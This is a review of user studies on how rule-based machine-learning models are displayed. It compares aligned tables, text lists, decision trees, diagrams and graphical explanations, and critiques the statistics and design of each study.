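The hypothesis about confidence failed. On estimation, all three aligned groups were slightly more confident than the SU group. On characterization, the SA and GA groups were more confident than the SU group, and the HA group was 0.08 points less confident. Yuan and colleagues conjecture that the extra time people spent on the text list may have cancelled out the advantage of its familiarity, but they did not measure familiarity. The aligned displays may also have stopped feeling unfamiliar, because participants had just watched a tutorial and passed two checks, and most people have used tables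 before.

The idea that people favour text was reasonable, though. *STL* (2023) compared raw formulas, trees and text as ways of presenting statements in formal logic. Performance did not differ significantly between them, but participants tended to prefer the text, and several stressed the importance of having the meaning of the symbols written out.

The effort ratings are hard to interpret because the short paper is inconsistent about the direction of the scale. Yuan and colleagues define it as running from 1 (high effort) to 5 (low effort). All three aligned groups gave lower ratings than the SU group, which on this scale would mean that the aligned displays took more effort. But Yuan and colleagues also report that the SU group felt the most effort, and they treat the −0.27 for SA as an improvement. Either the definition or the interpretation is reversed, and the longer version doesn't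 show which, because it gives the scale's range but not its direction.

The hypothesis about effort fails in either case. Yuan and colleagues had predicted that the text list would require much more effort, but the largest difference was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and for GA it was practically zero. Effort was measured crudely, with a single rating at the end of a 25-minute session, and each participant had seen only one display. The ratings may therefore have missed a difference in effort that would be expected from a display that saves 19 seconds per question.

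### What graphics added to an aligned table

Since the reported differences are all relative to SU, subtracting one from another gives the effect of encoding within the aligned layout. For graphical against symbolic predicates:

Estimation: −19.35 − (−18.40) = −0.95 seconds

Characterization: −11.49 − (−7.44) = −4.05 seconds

The full set of comparisons is:

| Comparison within the aligned layout | Estimation | Characterization |
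|---|---|---|
| Graphical against symbolic (GA − SA) | −0.95 s | −4.05 s |
| Hybrid against symbolic (HA − SA) | −0.23 s | −2.46 s |
| Hybrid against graphical (HA − GA) | +0.72 s | +1.59 s |

On estimation, the encoding made almost no difference. Aligned text alone achieved 95% of the saving from alignment and graphics combined. On characterization it achieved 65%, so graphics may have helped there. A designer who can only print text can still get most of the benefit by putting it in columns.

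The 4.05-second difference is much less certain than the savings from alignment. With 78 people in SA and 75 in GA, it exceeds the margin of error only if the standard deviation of people's average times is below about 13 seconds. With a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the interval would run from roughly −9 to +1 seconds. The 0.95-second difference on estimation would exceed its margin of error only with a standard deviation below 3 seconds, which is hardly plausible. Yuan and colleagues chart only the comparisons with SU and show no interval for the effect of encoding.

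They describe GA's advantage on characterization as non-negligible, at about 5% of the 32-second average time when compared with hybrid predicates and 12% when compared with symbolic predicates. This is a fair description of the averages, but the true effect could be close to zero.

A larger effect on characterization fits the task analysis. In estimation, the reader only has to check whether each predicate in a column matches a given value, and a short word such as "High" is quick to check. In characterization, the reader has to find which value occurs most often. With a column of strips, the reader can see whether most of the filled cells are on the right or the left, but a column of words has to be read.

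HA was slower than GA on both tasks, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Yuan and colleagues say they have no definite explanation, but suggest that people may have spent extra time reading the symbols.

This is plausible because the features had only three ordered levels. A strip already shows everything the text does, so someone who has learned to read the strips gains nothing from an "M" or an "H" beside them. The tutorial had also removed much of the uncertainty that labels are meant to prevent. Labels would be more useful for a numerical feature, where exact limits matter, or for people who see the display without any training. The gap between HA and GA was less than two seconds on each task, so it may be due to chance. The experiment gives no reason to think that hybrid predicates are better than graphical ones in a small ordinal table, and only weak evidence that they are worse.

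The comparison also cannot show which feature of the graphics helped. Yuan and colleagues say their graphical design represents values by both position and colour. If the benefit on characterization came from colour, for example because it made a run of High values stand out, uncoloured strips would not have the same effect, but coloured words might.

### Two displays that nobody saw

The experiment tested four of the six possible combinations of two layouts and three encodings. No group saw graphical or hybrid predicates in an unaligned list, so the experiment measured the effect of alignment only for text and the effect of graphics only in aligned tables.

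This matters if the two interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. If GU stands for the missing group with graphical predicates in an unaligned list, then

interaction = (GA − SA) − (GU − SU)

and nobody can calculate it without GU. Suppose that replacing words with strips in the text list would save 10 seconds per estimation question, because strips are easier to spot in a block of text. Alignment would then save only about 9 seconds with graphical predicates, half of what it saves with text. Or suppose that scattered strips would confuse people and cost them 5 seconds. Alignment would then save about 24 seconds. The published results are compatible with both.

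Yuan and colleagues left these groups out because they wanted to measure improvements over the usual text list. Adding two more groups of about 75 people each would also have raised the cost by half. But they also say they expect the effect of alignment to hold across different ways of encoding the predicates, which they could have tested with the missing groups.

### Who dropped out

The response-time limits may also have biased the result, because they excluded people based on an outcome the display was supposed to change. If the text list made some people extremely slow, the limits removed those people from the SU group and made the list look faster than it was. The true time saving would then be larger than reported.

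Dropouts and exclusions could also bias the results in favor of the new displays. People who could not understand the strips might have given up or failed one of the checks, leaving a more capable group to take the test in GA and HA.

It is not clear how many people the limits removed. Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people, analysed 303 and report that 10% dropped out. If the 338 include the dropouts, these account for nearly all of the 35 people not analysed, and the limits removed only one or two. If the 338 are the people who finished, the limits removed all 35. The final groups are similar in size, so a very uneven loss is unlikely. SU is the smallest group, which is consistent with the limits removing slightly more people from the text list.

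*How pre-processing decisions affect the reliability and validity of the approach–avoidance task* explains that researchers use fixed response-time cut-offs because very fast or slow responses probably reflect something other than the process of interest, such as trying to remember the instructions, but that the ideal cut-off remains unclear. Reactions in that task take about a second, whereas reading rules takes much longer and varies more. Yuan and colleagues preregistered their limits, so they could not choose them afterwards to get the most attractive result.

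### One rule set, one order, one type of feature

The experiment used only one test set of 18 rules, and the estimate of alignment's benefit comes from ten scored questions about them. A confidence interval from this experiment therefore describes how much the result might change with other participants, but not with other rules.

How much a table helps depends on the number of rules and features, so the 19-second saving is best taken as an estimate for rule sets of about this size.

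Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they covered a narrow range of conditions. They think the results likely extend to categorical and numerical features, but say this needs more work. The alignment results probably extend more easily than the encoding results, since finding the right column is the same task whatever the column contains. The comparison between text and graphics depends on how precisely each can show the values, and three ordered levels are easy to show graphically.

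Because the order was fixed, the experiment cannot show how alignment and ordering work together. The text list was also tidier than most, with its rules sorted by outcome and its features by frequency. A sorted and aligned table might save more than 19 seconds compared with a list in arbitrary order, but part of that saving would come from the sorting.

The displays were also static. Yuan and colleagues mention sorting, filtering and switching between displays as ways to make rule visualizations more powerful. These functions could also shrink the advantage of alignment, because a reader who can click on "Calcium" and see only the rules that include it doesn't have to do the searching that makes a text list slow.

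Participants used their display for less than half an hour. The researchers suggest that more practice with the unfamiliar designs might lead to larger improvements. Practice might also help readers of the text list, for instance by teaching them to skim for one word. A single session cannot show which group would gain more.

### Whether the result has held up

Yuan and colleagues warn that generalising from one study is difficult, but they call the effect of alignment extremely strong and expect it to be easy to replicate. They recommend aligned layouts with graphical or hybrid predicates, despite the extra space these take up.

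Their confidence in alignment is justified for tasks like the ones they tested. The estimation effect is too large to be due to chance, appeared in three separate groups, and went in the direction they had recorded in advance. It also agrees with Zheng and colleagues' findings on comparing patterns whose matching parts are next to each other. The evidence for recommending graphical predicates is much weaker, since it consists of a difference of a few seconds in one of the two tasks.

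As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the experiment. The publication list of Yuan, the first author, includes later tools for inspecting models but no second test of the same displays. Yuan and colleagues cited the 2021 result as a reason for using alignment in one of these tools, which they built in 2022. Their usability study tested whether 24 volunteers could read the new display but did not compare it with an unaligned version.

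Repeating the experiment would cost only $1,352 in payments to 338 participants at $4 each, and the code for the displays and the analysis is public.

Andrienko and colleagues write that the design of their 2026 tool for examining rules fits findings that feature alignment and visual predicate encoding "improve understanding". This claim goes further than the 2021 data, in which participants answered faster but about equally well.

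*FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a contrary result, but it tested a different task. Fifteen master's students in data science saw three displays of a single rule: the raw text from a rule-generating program, an existing design that puts the predicates in graphical blocks, and a new design, also called FIPER. The new design lists the features in order of importance to the prediction, draws a small chart for each and highlights the values the rule allows. The students had to say which features were in the rule, which predicates were insignificant and which one mattered most. They were slowest with FIPER but made the fewest errors with it, and ten of the 15 liked it best.

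So a graphical display with a consistent order does not always save time. But the students read one rule at a time, so they had nothing to compare down a column, which is where alignment should help. FIPER also showed them information that the raw text left out, including features that the rule didn't mention and the importance of each feature. Feature importance was directly relevant to two of the three questions. The extra information could explain both the lower error rate and the longer times.

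## Experiments comparing decision tables, trees and written rules

Researchers have compared decision tables, trees and written rules since the 1980s, with conflicting results. Tables performed best in a 2011 experiment, but trees beat them in experiments from 1986, 1992 and 1995. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' experiment, comparing a table with a rule set doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because a table automatically aligns features but also organises the logic differently.

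### The 2011 experiment in which tables came first

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. Each question in a binary tree has only two possible answers. Propositional rules are ordinary if-then rules, in which each predicate concerns one feature. An oblique rule puts a condition on a weighted sum of several features. Two invented rules for loan applications show the difference:

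```
Propositional:  If income < 2000 and debt > 500, then refuse
Oblique:        If 0.3 × income − 2 × debt < 100, then refuse
```

For an applicant with an income of 1,800 and a debt of 300, a reader can see at a glance that the propositional rule doesn't apply, because the debt is too small. To check the oblique rule, the reader has to work out that 0.3 × 1,800 − 2 × 300 is −60, which is below 100, so the rule applies. One oblique condition can replace many ordinary ones, but the reader has to do arithmetic each time they use it.

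Huysmans and colleagues measured participants' accuracy, response time and confidence as they solved problems using these formats. Tables did significantly better on all three. In a vote after the test, participants clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, who drew on the experiment when designing their own survey, report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that the participants were inexperienced students. Some questions asked participants to classify a new case (forward simulation), and others were logical questions, such as whether a general statement is true according to the model.

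Logical questions were considerably harder, and the stroke-risk clinic from the start of this report shows why. To classify one patient, a reader finds the one row or path that fits. But to check the statement "everybody over 60 with high blood pressure is at High risk", the reader has to consider patients with and without a prior stroke, because the statement doesn't specify which. Those patients fall under two different rows of the table, and the statement is true only because both rows lead to High.

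Piltaver and colleagues note that participants were good at judging which questions were difficult. This makes their higher confidence with tables more informative. If they had been as sure of their answers to hard questions as to easy ones, that confidence might only have shown that tables look trustworthy.

### What a table changes besides the layout

The clinic's rule set has four rules with seven predicates between them. Its decision table has four rows and nine filled cells. The two extra cells remove overlaps between the rules:

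| Rule in the set | Row in the table | Condition added |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure High, age over 60: High | No prior stroke, blood pressure High, age over 60: High | No prior stroke |
| No prior stroke, age 60 or under: Low | No prior stroke, blood pressure High, age 60 or under: Low | Blood pressure High |

A 70-year-old with high blood pressure and a prior stroke satisfies two rules in the rule set but only one row of the table. Someone using the table can therefore stop at the first match, while someone using the rule set has to check the remaining rules in case another one matches and gives a different result.

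Jan Vanthienen, who co-authored the 2011 experiment, had worked on such tables since at least the 1990s. Vanthienen, Mues and Timmermans showed how to automatically build a table that is complete (every possible case has an answer) and consistent (no case has conflicting answers), even when the patterns a program extracted from data contain anomalies. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) turned if-then rules extracted from a neural network into tables and decision diagrams, a more general form of tree in which branches can rejoin.

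The researchers who found that tables were best had also helped to develop them. They chose how to draw all four formats, and they knew more than most people about making good tables. That doesn't make the result wrong, especially since accuracy and response time leave little room for interpretation.

Tables may have beaten propositional rules partly because their rows are exclusive, meaning that only one row applies to each case. But paths in a tree are exclusive too, so this cannot explain why tables also beat trees. Alignment is a more plausible explanation, because a table has all the age conditions in one column, whereas in a tree questions about age can appear at different depths in different branches. Binary splits may also have put the trees at a disadvantage, because a binary tree needs two questions to separate Low, Medium and High, while a tree with three-way splits needs only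 one.

### Trees ahead of tables in programming tasks

The earliest of the experiments that favoured trees was about writing programs. In *Structured tools and conditional logic*, Vessey and Weber (1986) distinguished two tasks in programming conditional logic: taxonomizing, which is identifying the conditions that lead to each action, and sequencing, which is turning the result into lines of code in a workable order.

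Vessey and Weber compared decision tables, decision trees and structured English, which is text in a fixed pattern of "if", "else" and indentation. The participants were 124 student volunteers from information systems and computer science. In the first of three experiments, the students read a description of some logic in ordinary prose and rewrote it in one of the formats. In the second, they received the logic already in one of the formats and translated it into COBOL, a programming language. In the third, they went from prose to one of the formats and then to COBOL. Vessey and Weber counted errors in the form and the meaning of what the students wrote and timed their work.

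For taxonomizing, trees did better than structured English, and structured English did better than tables. For sequencing, trees and structured English did equally well, and both did better than tables. Vessey and Weber had expected tables to be good for taxonomizing because conditions and actions are easy to pick out in them.

These tasks are very different from reading a finished model. In the first experiment, students had to produce a table, and someone who makes mistakes while filling in a table might have no trouble using a correct one. In the second, participants read the rules but had to turn them into a program, which has to test conditions in some order. A programmer can copy that order from a tree or an indented text, but with a table has to decide which condition to test first.

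Tables may also become easier to write with practice. *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables* (Halverson, 1993) followed 30 undergraduates for eight weeks as they programmed expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge. After four weeks, the students covered the possible cases significantly more consistently when they wrote decision tables than when they wrote IF-THEN rules. The result concerns practice in only one skill, but it goes against the idea that tables are inherently hard to write.

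Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues (1992), in *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree*, pointed out that systems analysts show tables and trees both to programmers, who have to implement the logic, and to a system's future users, who have to check that the logic is right. The 1992 experiment used an investment game instead of a coding task, and trees helped more than tables, according to Figl, Mendling and colleagues (2018), in *What we know and what we do not know about DMN*.

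Subramanian and colleagues also argued that comparisons of tables and trees should take account of people's cognitive style, ability and background. They used analysis of covariance, which can adjust for such differences between participants. Nosek and Roth had already reported an advantage for trees in 1990. The two results support each other, but they are not fully independent because Nosek co-authored both studies.

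### The DEX experiment

The most detailed evidence for trees comes from a Slovenian study of DEX, a program for building expert systems that help people choose between options such as cars or job candidates. DEX can show the same decision rules in several formats. In *Razumljivost baz znanja kot dejavnik učinkovitosti ekspertnih sistemov za podporo odločanju*, Vizjak Pavšič, Musek and Rajkovič (1995) tested four of these formats on 266 people aged 17 to 30. Of these people, 102 were in their last year of secondary school, and the rest were university students in subjects including computing, mathematics and education.

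Each person received one format at random: 65 got tables of rules, 73 got trees, 68 got three-dimensional graphs and 60 got percentage weights. The weights' poor result is unsurprising because they show only how much each criterion counts, which is much less detail than the other formats contain.

The test covered five decisions: buying a car, evaluating a company's product lines, judging children's athletic talent, allocating housing loans and choosing a manager. Each decision had a simpler part with two features and five multiple-choice questions, and a more complex part with three features and ten questions. Participants had about 45 minutes to answer all 75 questions.

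Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues calculated an index of comprehensibility from the number of correct answers *P* and incorrect answers *N*:

index = (*P* − *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

An index of 1 means that every answer was correct, 0 means that half were, and −1 means that none were. The share of correct answers is therefore (1 + index) / 2:

| Format | Index | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.55 | 78% |
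| Tables of rules | 0.32 | 66% |
| Three-dimensional graphs | 0.26 | 63% |
| Weights | −0.07 | 47% |

People using trees scored about 11.5 percentage points higher than people using tables, or eight or nine more correct answers on the test. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With groups of 73 and 65 people, it would fall within the 95% margin of error only if the standard deviation of individual scores were above about 34 percentage points, which would be an enormous spread.

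Participants also rated the formats on seven-point scales. Trees scored 5.56 for comprehensibility and tables 4.74. The gap was larger for how easily they could survey the whole display, with trees at 5.09 and tables at 3.79. Participants apparently found the individual rows understandable but had trouble navigating the table.

Table readers' performance fell almost linearly as the decisions became more complex, while tree readers' performance hardly changed. Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues attribute this difference to how much searching each format required. A tree reader goes straight from the first question to the relevant answer and can ignore the other branches, while a reader of their tables had to look through much more of the display.

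Familiarity with the subject also contributed to the results. Table readers did worst on the complex housing-loan decision, which had an unfamiliar subject and confusing labels. The values for the housing criterion were variations on one abbreviation, roughly "priority", "more priority" and "most priority". The effect of complexity is therefore partly due to the unfamiliar subject and confusing labels, although tree readers did well on the same decision.

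The time limit may have exaggerated the difference. Table readers worked relatively slowly, and they gave noticeably fewer correct answers on the last decision, which some people didn't reach or rushed through. So the index measures both speed and understanding. An untimed test might well have produced a smaller gap in accuracy, with the rest of the difference appearing in response times.

### Text against wiring diagrams

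Although a graphical tree did well in both the 1986 and 1995 studies, experiments with LabVIEW, a commercial programming language in which people draw programs as diagrams, give good reason to doubt that pictures of logic are easier to follow than text.

In 1991, Green, Petre and Bellamy tested five people who had used LabVIEW for at least six months. Each answered questions about logic presented in two textual and two graphical forms, and they were much faster with text. In *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (1997), Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames repeated the experiment with nine programmers who had more than three years of programming experience but hardly any with LabVIEW.

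One textual form was a series of nested "if" statements, which is a decision tree written as indented text. The other started with the outcome. For the clinic, it would look like this:

```
High : if prior stroke | ( high blood pressure & over 60 )
Low  : if ( ¬ prior stroke & ¬ high blood pressure )
          | ( ¬ prior stroke & ¬ over 60 )
```

Here "&" means and, "|" means or, and "¬" means not. One graphical form, called gates, connected conditions to outcomes by wires running through the symbols engineers use for and, or and not. The other, called boxes, let the reader set switches to true or false to see which outcome followed.

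| Form | Average response time |
|---|---|
| Gates | 193 s |
| Boxes | 107 s |
| Nested text | 67 s |
| Outcome-first text | 57 s |

The programmers took 2.4 times as long with the diagrams as with the text, averaged over the two kinds of each. The difference between the two kinds of text is too small to mean much with nine people, whose times varied widely.

Some participants had complained that the wires in the gates diagram were hard to follow, especially where they crossed. Kiper and colleagues therefore changed the diagram so that clicking on a condition or an outcome highlighted the wires connected to it. They kept the logic, symbols and layout the same. A new group of nine programmers averaged 92 seconds with this version. This group was also about 13% faster in general, so the researchers adjusted the average to 104 seconds, which was still 46% less than with the original diagram.

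The second experiment also included technical non-programmers, such as engineers and technical managers. They too were faster with text than with diagrams, but diagrams slowed them by a smaller percentage than they slowed programmers (p = 0.04). Kiper and colleagues take this as evidence that programmers' long experience with code gives text an extra advantage. That may be right, but the percentage is an unreliable measure because it also depends on how long each group took with text. If diagrams added 80 seconds for everyone and non-programmers were slower with text, the non-programmers' percentage increase would be smaller.

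These results show that tree-shaped logic can be quick to read as indented text and slow to read as a diagram, so the success of trees in the other experiments probably depended on how the researchers drew them. None of these results compares tables with trees.

### Why the results conflict

The main comparisons are:

| Experiment | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vessey and Weber, first task | Students put prose logic into a given format | Trees, then structured English, then tables |
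| Vessey and Weber, second task | Students turned a given format into code | Trees and structured English equal, tables behind |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Participants played an investment game | Trees ahead of tables |
| Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues | Students and school pupils answered timed multiple-choice questions | Trees, then tables |
| Huysmans and colleagues | Inexperienced students classified cases and answered logical questions | Tables first |

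One popular explanation is cognitive fit, the theory that a format works best when it suits the task. For example, a table might suit reasoning from values to an outcome, and a tree might suit the reverse. Direction does matter for written logic. Green and colleagues gave participants the conditions and asked for the outcome (forward questions), or gave the outcome and asked for the conditions (backward questions). They found that the effect of question direction depended on whether the written form led from conditions to outcomes or the other way round.

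But direction does not explain why the experiments disagree about tables and trees. In 1986, trees beat tables both when students had to identify conditions and when they had to write code. In 2011, tables did better overall in a test with two kinds of question, and Huysmans and colleagues found only limited support for cognitive fit. The difference between reading and writing does not explain all the results either. It might account for the 1986 and 2011 results, since tables did badly when people had to write something, but in the DEX experiment people only read and trees still won.

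Reader experience doesn't explain the opposite results either, because the two groups of readers were similar. The participants in the DEX experiment had an average age of 19 and needed no special knowledge, and those in the 2011 experiment were also inexperienced. In Kiper and colleagues' work, experience changed the size of the advantage for text, but text was faster at both levels of experience. Still, a student who has used tables for years in other courses may read them better than one who hasn't, and Piltaver and colleagues criticise the 2011 experiment for testing only one homogeneous group of students.

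The exact design of the tables is a better candidate. In translation, the example that Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues give of a DEX table, which rates a product's position in the market, looks like this:

| Row | Price competitiveness | Quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above average | average or better | above average |
| 2 | average or better | above average | above average |
| 3 | average | average | average |
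| 4 | below average | any | below average |
| 5 | any | below average | below average |

The original is even more compressed, using an asterisk for "any" and ">" for "or better". A product above average on both features matches rows 1 and 2, and one below average on both matches rows 4 and 5. By the definitions used here, this is a rule set with aligned features, and its rows are not mutually exclusive, unlike those of the clinic's decision table.

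The overlaps make searching harder. To rate a product with an average price, a reader has to consider row 3, which says "average", and also rows 2 and 5, where the word that matters is "or better" or "any". The same logic with exclusive rows takes six rows instead of five:

| Price competitiveness | Quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| above average | average or better | above average |
| above average | below average | below average |
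| average | above average | above average |
| average | average | average |
| average | below average | below average |
| below average | any | below average |

All the rows for an average price are now together, so the reader finds the price first and then the quality within that group, as in a tree. Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues consider this shortcut the strength of trees, but table readers can use it only if the table groups its rows this way.

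The 2011 experiment came from a group that specialised in complete and consistent tables, so its participants very probably had tables more like the second one. This would explain much of the disagreement between the 2011 and DEX experiments, but it is a conjecture, because nobody has tested the same readers on a tree, a table with exclusive rows and a table with overlapping rows. It also does little to explain the 1986 result, since the students in the first task wrote the tables themselves.

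In *Investigating the impact of representation features on decision model comprehension*, Djurica, Kummer and colleagues (2025) varied whether people saw a tree or a table, whether its structure was expanded or "frugal" (roughly, written out in full or cut down), and whether it was in colour. They concluded that the choice between tree and table has to be judged together with structure and colour. Colour could make up for a format that didn't suit the task.

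Many companies write their decision rules in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard in which decision tables are one of the most widely used forms. DMN lets designers put rules in rows, in columns or in a grid with one feature on each side. It also has several policies for rows that overlap, such as using the first match or the one with the highest priority. Figl and colleagues suggest testing whether some of these policies are harder to understand and lead to more errors. They also suggest that software could offer a tree as an additional view of a complex table. Given the evidence, offering both views is safer than choosing one format for everybody, and a table with exclusive rows, sorted by its first column, already has much of the structure of a tree.

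## Experiments showing one rule as text or as a graphic

Software that explains a single prediction often shows one rule, such as an anchor, instead of the whole model. The choice between sets, tables and trees hardly matters when there is only one rule to read, but the designer still has to decide whether to show it as text or as a graphic. Julien Delaunay, Luis Galárraga, Christine Largouët and Niels van Berkel tested this choice in *Impact of Explanation Techniques and Representations on Users' Comprehension and Confidence in Explainable AI*, published in an ACM journal in 2025. They concluded that the kind of explanation mainly affected comprehension, while graphical display affected confidence.

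### What a graphic can add to one rule

In Yuan and colleagues' table of 18 rules, graphics seemed to save time only when readers were looking for a common value down a column. With a single rule, there is no column to search, and the reader checks each predicate once against one case, which is easy to do with text. Readers can easily see that a 25-year-old satisfies "age between 23 and 26", but with a strip they must work out which ages the filled places represent.

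A graphic could still help people compare a case with the limits of the rule. If a scale shows both the permitted age range and the patient's age, the reader can see how close the patient is to the limits, which a reader of the text would have to work out by subtracting.

A graphic can also show information the rule doesn't state, such as how much each predicate contributes to the prediction. Delaunay and colleagues drew their rules this way, so their experiment doesn't test the predicate encoding that Yuan and colleagues studied.

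### Rules drawn as stacked bars

Delaunay (2023) described the experiment in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* while the article was still under review. The researchers trained two neural networks, one to predict a defendant's risk of reoffending from 8 features and one to predict a person's weight category from 15 features, mostly about habits. Each network predicted one of four ordered outcomes, from "very low risk" to "very high risk" or from "underweight" to "obese". The reoffending network was right for 67% of test cases and the weight network for 78%.

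The researchers generated three kinds of explanation for each prediction: feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals. A feature attribution gives each feature a number showing how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The rules were of a type called anchors. A counterfactual lists changes to the case that would change the prediction.

One rule in the obesity domain had three predicates: a family history of obesity, an age between 23 and 26, and no physical activity. The graphical version had a bar for each predicate, roughly like this:

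```
Family history of obesity   ██████████            50%
Age between 23 and 26                 ████        71%
No physical activity                      ████    90%
```

The model predicts "obese" for 50% of people with a family history of obesity, 71% of those who are also between 23 and 26, and 90% of those who meet all three conditions. The length of each bar shows how much its condition raises this percentage, so the second bar stands for 21 percentage points and the third for 19. Background colours mark the regions for the four outcomes.

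The text version was a bulleted list with one item per predicate, and each item also described how much its predicate increased the model's confidence. The experiment therefore compared two ways of presenting a rule with weights, and participants never saw a plain if-then sentence.

The lengths of the bars depend on the order of the predicates, a weakness that the experiment didn't examine. Delaunay told participants that the bars showed how important a person's answers were to the prediction. But if the model predicts "obese" for 60% of all physically inactive people, putting that predicate first would make its bar 60 points long instead of 19, even though the rule would be the same. A reader could easily conclude from the drawing above that family history matters most, when its bar may be the longest only because it came first.

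### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 280 people through Prolific, 140 for each domain. In each domain, each of six groups of 20 saw one kind of explanation in one form, and a control group of 20 saw the model's predictions without explanations.

Each participant judged four people. For each one, they first made their own prediction and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Then they saw the model's prediction, with an explanation unless they were in the control group, and selected the features they thought the model had used. They could then change their prediction, and they again rated their confidence, as well as how well they felt they understood the model. At the end, they filled in questionnaires about trust, understanding and satisfaction.

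To measure comprehension, the researchers compared the features a participant selected with those the explanation presented as important:

precision = features both selected and in the explanation / features selected

recall = features both selected and in the explanation / features in the explanation

Suppose someone saw the obesity rule and selected family history, physical activity, snacking and transport. Two of these four features are in the rule, so precision is 50%. The rule has three features, so recall is 67%.

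### Comprehension depended on the kind of explanation

The researchers tested each effect with an *F* statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation among people within them. It is around 1 when a factor makes no difference. The main results in Delaunay's 2023 analysis were:

| Measure | Domain | Kind of explanation | Text or graphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Reoffending | 16.24 (p < 0.001) | 0.13 |
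| Precision | Obesity | 31.42 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 |
| Recall | Reoffending | 1.58 | 3.00 (p < 0.1) |
| Recall | Obesity | 6.37 (p < 0.001) | 2.85 (p < 0.1) |
| Change in confidence | Reoffending | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| Change in confidence | Obesity | 0.12 | 8.22 (p < 0.01) |
| Trust questionnaire | Reoffending | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Trust questionnaire | Obesity | 0.42 | 0.55 |

In the obesity domain, median precision was about 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with feature attributions, and about 0.3 with counterfactual explanations, which was no better than in the control group. The effect on precision is convincing because it appeared in both domains, with different participants.

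The experiment shows less clearly that rules gave people a better understanding of the model. Participants only had to find the relevant features in the explanation. Every feature in a rule counted as relevant, whereas readers of a feature attribution had to decide how important a feature must be to count. A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have to change for the model to give a different output, and people who saw one tended to add features that they personally associated with obesity. Delaunay suggests that "what if" questions would suit counterfactual explanations better. The experiment also didn't include forward simulation, so it cannot show whether people who saw a rule could predict the model's output for somebody else.

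In the obesity domain, whether text or graphics led to better recall depended on the type of explanation. People found more of the relevant features with text when they had a rule or a feature attribution, and with graphics when they had a counterfactual explanation. This interaction was significant (p < 0.01), but each combination had only 20 people and the result did not recur in the other domain. The limited evidence on comprehension therefore favours text for single rules.

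### Graphics raised confidence in one domain

In the obesity domain, when participants had initially disagreed with the model (61% of the time), those who saw graphics gained more confidence than those who saw text. In the reoffending domain, the form of the explanation made almost no difference to confidence.

Delaunay calls this measure "trust", but participants were rating their confidence in their own predictions. Graphics did not significantly affect scores on the questionnaire about trust in the AI, or how often people changed their answer to match the AI's. So participants who became more confident after seeing a graphic did not necessarily trust the AI more.

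There is also a risk that the effect is a fluke. The 2023 analysis tests text against graphics on nine measures in two domains, which makes 18 tests, and this is the only one with a significant main effect. If graphics made no difference to anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.01 would be

1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%

The figure is rough because the tests are not fully independent, but it is high enough that the effect needs repeating before designers rely on it. Yuan and colleagues' data don't support the effect either, since people with aligned graphics were slightly less confident than those with aligned text.

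Delaunay suspects that graphics look complex and so make people think more work went into the explanation, but the experiment did not measure how complex people found the displays.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their precision or recall, so even if graphics do raise confidence, that does not show that they improve comprehension. The usefulness of extra confidence depends on whether the final prediction is right, which experiments on decisions made with AI advice can test.

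### Charts and text in other explanations

Studies of feature attributions have not consistently found that people trust graphics more than text. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public and medical students cancer-risk predictions for fictitious patients. Some explanations were charts based on SHAP, a popular but fairly complicated attribution method. Others used a simpler method that changes one feature at a time to a healthy baseline and reports the effect on the predicted risk. These appeared either as charts or as sentences stating, for instance, that difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.793%.

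Only the text version of the simpler method did better than the SHAP charts on perceived comprehension and trust. Rago and colleagues take this as a sign that people preferred text. That inference would be safest if text did better than the chart of the same numbers in a direct comparison, because one version can pass a significance threshold that the other narrowly misses. They also cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but often misinterpreted them.

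In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 546 people in total and found that bar charts and waterfall charts worked equally well for questions about predicted house prices. Waterfall charts are more elaborate, joining the bars end to end to show how the features' contributions add up, but they gave no clear advantage even on questions about adding contributions.

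*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested five explanation displays, including one for Anchors rules, in user studies with 818 non-experts. The better people understood biased models, the less they trusted them, largely because they noticed the bias. Changing only the design of a display could also make people perceive less bias and trust the same model slightly more. A display that raises trust may therefore be hiding a model's bias.

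### Ratings of raw and processed rules

Designers can also replace hard-to-read rules with a summary. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, using a 301-rule model that predicts the risk of arm lymphedema, swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. Each rule combines numerical conditions on medical features.

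The researchers grouped related features into factors, such as smoking, and calculated each factor's weight from the rules that applied to the patient. Thirty people, some of them AI experts, then rated three outputs for four realistic patient profiles: the raw propositional rules, a radar chart and a list of factors with percentages. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* also compares these three outputs.

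Participants rated each version from 1 to 5 for interpretability and usefulness. They rated the raw rules significantly lower than the radar chart and the list on both scales. For interpretability, the difference from either alternative was large, at about 1.4 standard deviations of individual participants' rating differences. Ratings of the chart and the list did not differ significantly, so participants apparently cared more about the processing than about whether the result was graphical. Experts and non-experts gave similar ratings, but with 30 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

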